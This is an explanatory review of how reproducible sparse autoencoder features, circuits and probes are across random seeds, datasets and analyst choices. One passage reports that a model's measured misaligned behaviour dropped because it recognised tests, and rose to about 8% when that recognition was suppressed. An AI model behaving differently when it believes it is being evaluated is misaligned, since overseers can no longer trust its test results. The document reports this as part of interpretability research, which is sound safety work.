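# Reproducibility of Sparse Autoencoder Features, Circuits and Probes Across Seeds and Datasets

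## What features, circuits and probes are, and what can vary between two studies

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Developers choose how a network learns, but its computation comes from training, which adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until the outputs fit the data. Researchers in the field mostly report three kinds of finding. A feature is a direction in the numbers the network computes internally that seems to represent something, such as legal language or the percent sign. A circuit is a small part of the network that seems to carry out a task. A probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers the network computes internally.

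*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists among its weaknesses that the results of many techniques vary with seemingly irrelevant factors, and that papers often do not report by how much. A second team using another random seed, other data or an equally defensible method might therefore not find the same thing.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed once training ends. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers still use because it is small enough to analyze in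 detail, has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

Each layer adds something to that running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is:

after = before + attention(before) + MLP(before + attention(before))

The attention part consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. A head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the position's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, usually into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the final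 vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron, one number in an activation vector, is often hard to interpret. A popular hypothesis is that this happens because networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate these directions. It rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

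Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the equations for the two versions that matter most here. For an activation vector x, the older ReLU version computes:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per feature and gives each feature a score, the vectors b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result, z, records how active each feature is on this token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes, its decoder vector, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts everything to minimise a loss:

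loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, and it makes the code sparse. Without it, thousands of features could be active at once, and nobody could interpret them. Researchers usually also fix the length of every decoder vector at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match.

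The TopK version drops the penalty and puts the sparsity into the encoder:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose four features have scores of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1. ReLU keeps the first three, and during training the penalty pushes all three down, including the 5 needed for reconstruction. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 5 and the 2 unchanged. The analyst sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, and that the gap widens as SAEs get larger.

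*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) mainly used SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 features, 64 of which are active on any one token. Researchers usually measure how well an SAE reconstructs the original activation by explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation.

The word "feature" has more than one meaning. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. In most SAE papers it means one learned unit of an SAE, which researchers identify by its decoder vector. The loss above trains the SAE to copy activations without regard to what later layers do with them, so the model may not use that unit for anything. SAE features also come in no particular order, so feature 12 in one SAE has no special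 relation to feature 12 in another. Anyone comparing two SAEs must first match their features by the similarity of their decoder vectors.

### Circuits and the indirect object identification task

A transformer can also be drawn as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, counting each head's three inputs separately. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.

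The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task it called indirect object identification, or IOI. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated these clean prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Each clean prompt has a corrupted partner with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). The corrupted prompt has no right answer. Comparing the model's runs on the two prompts isolates the part of the computation that depends on which name repeats.

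Much of the task's appeal is that it is easy to score. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 audit of the same model and task, counted a success only when the next token was the right name, and found a success rate of 79.7%. Both figures can be correct because a model can give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" while giving "his" or "the" a higher logit than either.

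Researchers find out which components matter by ablation, replacing a component's activation with another value to see how the output changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and the rest of the network may never have received it. Wang and colleagues used the component's average activation over the corrupted prompts. Averaging removes what varies between those prompts (the names) and keeps what they share (that a name belongs in this position). A third option is to use the activation from a single corrupted prompt.

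Working backwards from the logits, Wang and colleagues described a three-step procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer later attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that had seemed inactive took over their function, so how important a head looks depends on which others have already been removed. They tested the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remained. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but this figure varies a great deal with the details of the ablation.

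That work was largely manual. Later methods automate the search, and the fast ones estimate the importance of every edge at once. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores an edge by

score ≈ (gradient of the metric with respect to the edge) × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph. The analyst then keeps the highest-scoring edges, and has to decide how many.

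### Probes

A probe starts from a property that the researcher has already named. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the recipe: run texts through the model, collect the activations at some layer, label each one with the property, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used English parts of speech, with 45 possible labels for each word. Their linear probe and their simplest MLP probe, for an activation h, are:

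linear: softmax(Ah + b)

MLP: softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so with two labels its boundary in activation space is always flat. The MLP probe's boundary can bend. For example, if a word is a noun exactly when one of two numbers in the activation is high but not both, a small MLP probe can get every case right, but no linear probe can.

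Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations still contain all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task, whether or not the model has computed anything useful for it. To detect this, they proposed selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a task with random labels. Belinkov stresses that even when a probe scores well, the model may not use the property in its predictions.

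### What can change between two studies

In Belinkov's formal account, a probe's score depends on the probe, the data used to train and test it, the model, and the model's training data. The same goes for SAEs and circuits. Two studies of the same question can differ in four ways.

| What changes | SAE features | Circuits | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed of the analysis tool | Starting weights of the SAE | Nothing for many methods; starting values where training selects the edges | Starting weights, order of examples |
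| Data | Text that supplies the activations | Clean and corrupted prompts | Labelled examples |
| Analyst's choices | Dictionary size, sparsity rule, k or λ | Ablation value, nodes or edges, metric, circuit size | Linear or MLP, layer, regularisation |
| Studied model | Another model, training run or checkpoint | The same | The same |

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the effect of the seed by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the starting weights. Unknowingly using the same seed can also mislead researchers. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched SAE features across neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs' makers told them that every SAE in that public collection had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably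 depend on it.

In other papers, "seed" often means something else. Edge attribution patching has no random start, so a seed in a circuit study usually picks the prompts. Mahale states that this is true of his experiment and that his seed variation is variation in data. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 study of causal interventions, a single seed changes the split of the prompts, the directions the researchers planted in the model, and the starting point of the search. A fixed seed also does not guarantee an identical rerun. When the same study reran one configuration with the same seed and code on a different graphics processor, several detection scores moved by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

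The effect of changing the data itself is easiest to see with probes. *False Sense of Security*, a 2025 study of probes that flag harmful requests, reports a probe that was 99.6% accurate on the dataset it was trained on and 29.5% accurate on another.

The analyst's choices are harder to notice because each looks reasonable by itself. Miller and colleagues list six decisions behind a single circuit ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to break a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all six decisions the same way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, a 2026 paper on automated data analysis, cites an example of the same problem in social science, in which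 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy and reached substantially different estimates that were not due to error or lack of skill.

The last thing that can vary is the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, points out that most circuit analyses examine one model, often at one checkpoint (a saved state from a single moment in training). A result can therefore be stable across seeds, prompts and methods and still hold only for that network. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which builds maps from one model to another, shows how much variation between models adds to the uncertainty. Its 95% intervals were two to three times wider when it resampled models than when it resampled pairs of models, because pairs that share a model are not independent.

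### Reproducible, identifiable, useful

Discussions of instability often conflate three properties, of which reproducibility is the simplest. A finding is reproducible if it recurs when one of the four things above changes, and a claim of reproducibility is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

A research question is identifiable if, given unlimited data, it would have only one answer. For SAEs, Barez and colleagues suppose that a true dictionary D* and sparse feature activations z* generate the model's activations h, plus noise ε, so that h = D*z* + ε. The SAE is identifiable if training recovers D* and z*, apart from harmless differences in the order and scale of the features.

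*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, gives a simple example of how a sparse autoencoder can fail. Reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose their directions are perpendicular, each has length one, and both are always active with the same strength a. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces their sum exactly. It also lowers the L1 penalty from 2a to about 1.41a or, if the autoencoder allows only k active features, takes one of the k places instead of two. More data of the same kind will not help separate the two features.

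In this example every seed may well return the same merged feature, so the result can be reproducible without being the dictionary that generated the data. Conversely, separate training runs can miss the best dictionary even when there is only one, because, as Paulo and Belrose note, the SAE loss has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves.

A finding is useful if it helps somebody do something. One measure in Barez and colleagues' survey is the chance that a person fixes a model's error with the explanation, minus the chance without it. A finding can score well on this measure even if a second SAE does not reproduce it. Paulo and Belrose also judge SAE features by usefulness, and would treat them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations and not as a full list of what the model uses. For some purposes, though, usefulness depends partly on agreement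 between analysts. Mahale writes about the technical documentation that European law requires for high-risk AI systems, and applies an audit standard under which a second competent analyst, with the same system and the same tool, should file a compatible account. A circuit that taught its discoverer a great deal about GPT-2 can still fail that standard.

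## Four views of what an unstable result means

Researchers disagree about which of these properties a finding needs. A feature in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. Its closest assigned match in an SAE trained with another seed responded to characters inside longer words, and the two vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Whether the first feature reveals something about the language model depends on what one thinks an SAE feature is, and the literature contains four main views.

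### Recurrence as a condition of discovery

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that features have to recur before they can support scientific claims. They call features consistent when independent training runs, on the same data and with the same architecture, produce equivalent sets of them. In the strict version, every vector a in one dictionary has its own partner a′ in the other, with a = λa′ for some nonzero λ. To measure how close two real dictionaries come to this, they pair the features one to one in the way that maximizes average similarity in direction, and report that average.

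Their main reason is that results should accumulate. If the Supreme Court feature exists in only one dictionary, a second team cannot check its explanation or a circuit built from it. Consistency also saves labour, because without it researchers must explain thousands of features again for every new SAE. When a company publishes a dictionary but keeps the training data private, outsiders cannot look up the texts that activate a feature, and recurrence across runs is then one of the few signs that the feature is more than an accident of one run. Song and colleagues add that many researchers already rely on consistency without testing it. Researchers who steer a model by adding a feature's vector to its activations, or who delete features to remove a capability, treat those features as definite things.

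Song and colleagues also think that consistency is attainable, and they support this with a theorem. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most k dictionary vectors, and two different combinations of k or fewer vectors never produce the same activation. Given enough varied examples, any two such dictionaries that reproduce the data perfectly must be identical apart from order and scale. TopK SAEs fix k by construction, so Song and colleagues expect them to come closest to these conditions.

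The conditions are hard to meet, however. Real SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and the theorem as Song and colleagues state it uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For an SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active, that number has more than 360 digits. A much smaller set might be enough, so features may still recur, but the theorem does not guarantee it for the SAEs that people actually train.

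Song and colleagues accept that a single run can be a good source of ideas. They object when a researcher uses one to make a claim about causes or safety, because nobody has said how much stability is enough or checked that the result has it. They also reject the suggestion to ignore unstable features and study circuits instead, since a circuit made of features is no more reliable than those features.

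Recurrence is an imperfect sign of truth, though. The merged feature described earlier could recur in every run and still be wrong. Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data show the opposite case. When an SAE had more features than the data, each run matched the true features closely, but the runs matched one another less well. Several vectors could acceptably represent the same true feature, and different runs learned different ones. A low consistency score is therefore a good reason to look further but does not prove that either dictionary is mistaken.

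### One structure, several descriptions

Gerasimov and colleagues ask a narrower question. When a feature fails to reappear, is its direction missing from the second dictionary, or has the second SAE described the same region of activation space with different vectors? A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let one SAE have these three vectors:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and let the other have these, which are also perpendicular to one another and of length one:

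(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and researchers usually count two features as the same when their similarity is at least 0.7. The highest similarity between a vector in the first set and one in the second is ⅔, so no feature counts as having recurred, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Sparsity should determine which set is right. If the data contain one feature of the first set at a time, the second set needs three vectors to reconstruct what the first can with one, so a sparse autoencoder should learn the first. But the choice remains open when many true features are packed into a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model in which some of the true features all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the plane but learned different directions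 within it. In GPT-2, too, the features that rarely recurred were concentrated in a part of the space that other seeds also found. Someone who holds this view would check whether several features of the second SAE together cover the direction of the Supreme Court feature.

A test on subspaces is easier to pass than a test on features, and perhaps too easy. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space will normally both span the whole space, so comparing their full spans would show agreement whatever the dictionaries had learned. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the unstable features, but by their measure even these spread over about six tenths of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about six tenths of an average vector's squared length, so the overlap is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. They also say that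 their evidence supports one mechanism of instability but does not prove that every unstable feature comes from it.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding argument for circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted circuits for a simple copying task, using prompts made of either rare or common tokens. The circuits had different edges, but the edges found with only one kind of prompt worked almost as well on the other kind. A researcher who saw only the different edges would usually conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

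Their explanation starts from redundancy. A model often has two routes to the same answer, either of which is enough by itself. The extraction method, ACDC, tests edges one after another and removes those whose loss changes the output least. Cutting route A changes the output little while route B still works. Once A is gone, cutting B would destroy the behaviour, so B stays in the circuit. If the method had cut B first, A would have stayed instead. Slight differences between prompts can determine which route is cut first, so each extraction returns one of several interchangeable circuits.

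A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table, and confirmed by separate ablations that the rules used different components. Circuits for one rule failed on the other, so their tests can detect a real difference. But the tests compared connections between whole components, so they would have missed specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

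Mahale disagrees with them directly. He varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits could not stand in for one another. Both results may be right, because changing the frequency of the tokens does not change the analyst's question, whereas changing the ablation or the metric can change what the circuit is supposed to explain.

### Findings as statistical estimates

Statisticians have long had a way of talking about results that change with the sample. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply it to circuits. For each edge e, they say, the analyst is really after an average over all prompts of the relevant kind:

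μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

Here S is the change in the model's output when we replace the edge's activation on the clean prompt x with its activation on the corrupted prompt x′. Analysts can't test every prompt, so they average S over a few hundred and keep the edges that score highest. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's score varies considerably from prompt to prompt even when calculated exactly, and that the fast approximations add more noise.

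Choosing a cut-off makes results less stable. Suppose 10 edges lie clearly above it, and 20 more lie so close that each has an even chance of being included, depending on the choice of prompts. Two analysts who choose their prompts independently will each report about 20 edges. They will share about 15 of the roughly 25 that at least one of them found, an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.6. Neither has made a mistake, and they disagree only about edges of middling importance, which a single published circuit would show as simply in or out.

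Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers resample the prompts, repeat the whole analysis and report how much the circuit changes, and perhaps eventually publish a distribution over circuits instead of a single one. They distinguish noise from estimating scores, which better approximations can reduce, from variation that arises when an edge matters for some prompts and not for others. No improvement in method will remove the second kind, and in that case a single circuit for the whole task may not exist.

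They also caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because some of it could disappear with more data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence on that question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation, so an incomplete search cannot explain their results. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and more than one algorithm fitted the same network. It is less clear how far these findings apply to language models.

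*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to the whole field. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis falsely detected activity related to the people's emotions because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. SAEs, probes and circuit methods have all produced plausible explanations of such networks, so the position paper recommends that researchers run their method on this kind of null model before they believe its output.

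The same paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. With a probe or an SAE, there may be too little evidence to choose between many models that predict equally well, and researchers can respond by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed. With a circuit method, the network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient, and researchers can intervene in more varied ways until the pathways can be told apart. Where neither works, researchers should report the whole set of explanations that fit. For the Supreme Court feature, this would mean training many SAEs, reporting the share in which the feature returned, and comparing that with the result for SAEs trained on a random network.

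### Decompositions as tools

Paulo and Belrose draw a more relaxed conclusion from their own result. They see the search for features as one for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space into categories", which can be divided further. One SAE might have a single feature for punctuation while another has separate features for commas and brackets, and neither is obviously wrong. They also found that larger SAEs agreed less across seeds than smaller ones, so scale alone seems unlikely to lead to one final list of features.

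Proponents of this view acknowledge that it undermines a goal some researchers had, which was to list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that the model would never lie. That requires a complete list. If each SAE misses meaningful features that another SAE finds, then the absence of a deception feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since gone further in the same direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025, the team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. In one task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it.

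The team's best argument is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and concluded that it had learned little from this about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place.

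Google DeepMind also cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nobody involved had a full account of what was happening inside the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given the day after the statement came out, uses the same case to argue for testing methods on concrete safety goals.

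By this standard, it would not matter much that the Supreme Court feature failed to recur if it had helped someone notice how the model handles legal citations and a separate experiment had confirmed the idea. Song and colleagues would not object to that use either. The disagreement is over citing the feature itself as the result.

Critics have objected to the pragmatic position on two grounds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares its interest in usefulness but notes that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty. A steering vector's success in one experiment is itself a finding that should replicate. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that asking for a payoff within ten years steers people away from deep science, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to forecast the uses of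 their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

### The realist's reply, and the hope for better methods

A realist would object that the network runs a particular computation, whether or not anyone has found it, so when two runs disagree, the method is at fault. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not try to refute this, but argues that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because a true algorithm is of no use to researchers whose evidence cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

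In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025, Leo Gao argues that researchers should aim for full understanding of models. Gao is a researcher at OpenAI and first author of the paper on scaling SAEs. He likens using indirect evidence about a model to debugging a program with print statements, which give a few confusing clues at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. He also argues that engineers who do not know why a fix works cannot tell when it will stop working, which matters because later AI systems may differ greatly from present ones.

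Gao thinks the methods are improving. The indirect object circuit needed 26 whole attention heads, but his group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen smaller parts. These circuits also pass a harder test, in which everything outside the circuit is set to its average value over general training text. He admits the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models to have sparse connections instead of explaining an existing model. Sparse connections should leave fewer redundant routes for an extraction method to choose between, which would help with the problem that Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. But Gao bases his argument on simplicity and faithfulness, and reports no measurement of whether a second run would find the same circuit.

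A critic replying to Gao's essay doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and added that models compensate for ablated parts, which makes clean explanations hard to get in practice. When techniques score low on strict tests, Gao wants to keep the tests and raise the scores. He writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests he can think of.

For SAEs, the evidence is mixed on whether better methods will remove the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. The older ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed activations less well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed improvements, such as limiting the capacity of probes or comparing with random baselines, are statistical controls that researchers have introduced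 one at a time, and that it would be simpler to adopt them deliberately.

### Where the views part

The four views disagree first about how much results vary, and the measurements conflict too. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs to be among the most consistent kinds they compared, but Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found them less stable than ReLU SAEs. This may be partly because an average similarity gives partial credit for near misses, while a count of matches above 0.7 excludes them. Song and colleagues also tuned each kind of SAE for consistency before comparing them.

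The proposed causes of instability call for different experiments. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which suggests trying other training methods. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right that the true features are concentrated in a shared subspace, a better optimiser will still find several equally good solutions. Collecting more prompts reduces noise from a small prompt set, but it does not reduce redundancy inside the model.

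One way to test whether the unstable features matter is to delete them and measure how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions become. A small decline would reassure anyone who wants to describe most of what a model does. It would be less reassuring to someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour, because a feature that is active on very few tokens can hardly affect an average.

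For circuits, the dispute is over whether different structures do different things, which can be tested by running each circuit on the other's prompts. If a circuit found on one set of prompts works equally well on another, the difference in edges is not evidence of a second mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues and Mahale both ran tests of this general kind and got opposite answers, so the outcome depends a good deal on what they varied and how they scored the result.

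The criterion for passing is the hardest point to settle by experiment. Song and colleagues want features to pair up across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues would accept a recurring subspace, and Bayat Makou and colleagues would accept circuits that can replace one another. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of more than 0.8 between circuits from resampled data, and Google DeepMind judges a method by whether it solved the task. Showing that a model has one particular circuit for a behaviour requires searching for a second one and not finding it, while showing that a certain edit stops the behaviour requires only that the edit keep working on new prompts.

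## How many features recur when only the random seed changes

The simplest way to test whether SAE features recur is to retrain the SAE and change only the seed that sets its starting weights. Researchers who have done this report that from 30% to over 90% of features recur. The results vary partly because the SAEs differ and partly because researchers count recurring features differently.

### Matching two dictionaries

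A comparison starts with the cosine similarity of every feature in one dictionary to every feature in the other:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Decoder vectors usually have length one, which leaves only the dot product to compute. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
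| A3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Under the maximum cosine rule, a feature in A counts as shared if its cosine similarity to the closest feature in B is at least 0.7. The highest similarities for A1, A2 and A3 are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.65, so two of the three features are shared. But A1 and A2 both match B1. If we start from B instead, only B1 has a match above the threshold, so one of the three features is shared.

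One-to-one matching gives each feature in A its own partner in B, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, with a total of 1.75. The second best swaps B2 and B3 and totals 1.65. Only A1–B1 has a similarity above 0.7, so this rule finds one shared feature. A2 also resembles B1, but B1 is already paired with A1, and no other feature in B resembles A2.

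Two dictionaries of 32,768 features can be paired in too many ways to check each one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of about 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

In practice the two rules nearly agree. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of recurring features with either rule, because the Hungarian algorithm usually paired a feature with its nearest neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues measured an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two rules matched. Situations like the one around B1 must therefore be rare, and researchers can use the rule that takes less compute with little effect on the results.

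The choice of vectors to compare may matter more. Paulo and Belrose match features once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They call a feature shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. According to the EleutherAI post, that threshold excludes more than 99% of the features on which the two matchings differ. Gerasimov and colleagues use only decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average maximum cosine, the fraction of features whose maximum cosine exceeds 0.7, and the strict count that requires the encoder and decoder to agree.

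### From two runs to nine

Early evidence suggested that most SAE features recur between seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which over 90% did. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that two seeds gave similar features, as measured by maximum cosine similarity. They also found that stability depended on the training objective. SAEs trained to preserve the model's final output, without reconstructing the activations, learned quite different features from seed to seed. Adding a penalty for disturbing the activations in later layers made the features similar again.

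In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using 8 billion tokens of text. SAEs trained from two seeds shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. The EleutherAI post describes the same Pythia setup and the same criterion but reports 53%, and the later paper does not explain the change. I would not treat any of these percentages as accurate to within ten points.

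Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight, so some features must be much more likely to go unmatched than others. The share of unique features fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero. This suggests some features would stay unique however many SAEs one trained, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

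Features that activated often tended to have a counterpart in every run, and rare ones tended to have none. However, many unmatched features were active more often than features that recurred in every run.

Some unmatched features are also interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to distinguish 100 text sequences that activate the feature from 100 that do not. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in a single run also scored well. One responded to definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE, at a similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs because one explanation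 scored high and the other low, so the examples show that interpretable features can be missing from a run, but not how often.

They also varied the settings one at a time. Larger dictionaries and SAEs with a larger k shared a smaller fraction of their features, while longer training raised the overlap. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

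Gemma Scope, Google's collection of public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, cannot be used to measure how many features recur across random seeds, because all of its SAEs started from the same seed.

### Reappearance probability

A comparison of two SAEs sorts features into shared and unshared, but a feature that returns in half of all runs is neither. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate, for each feature, the probability that an independently trained SAE contains a match. They choose one SAE as the anchor, and for its feature i they compute:

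p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

The recurrence rate of feature i is estimated as p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ/N, where N is the number of other SAEs and Xᵢ is the number of those with at least one decoder vector whose cosine similarity with feature i is 0.7 or more. For 96 SAEs trained on the activations after layer 7 of GPT-2, N is 95, so a feature with a match in 57 of the others gets 0.6. If the runs are independent, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution and the standard error of p̂ᵢ is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true recurrence rate. The standard error is at most about 0.05 with 95 comparisons but can reach 0.35 with two.

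A feature counts as stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the SAEs it is compared with (p̂ ≥ 0.95), and unstable if it has a match in at most 5% (p̂ ≤ 0.05). With 95 comparisons, a stable feature has a match in 91 or more SAEs and an unstable one in four or fewer. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

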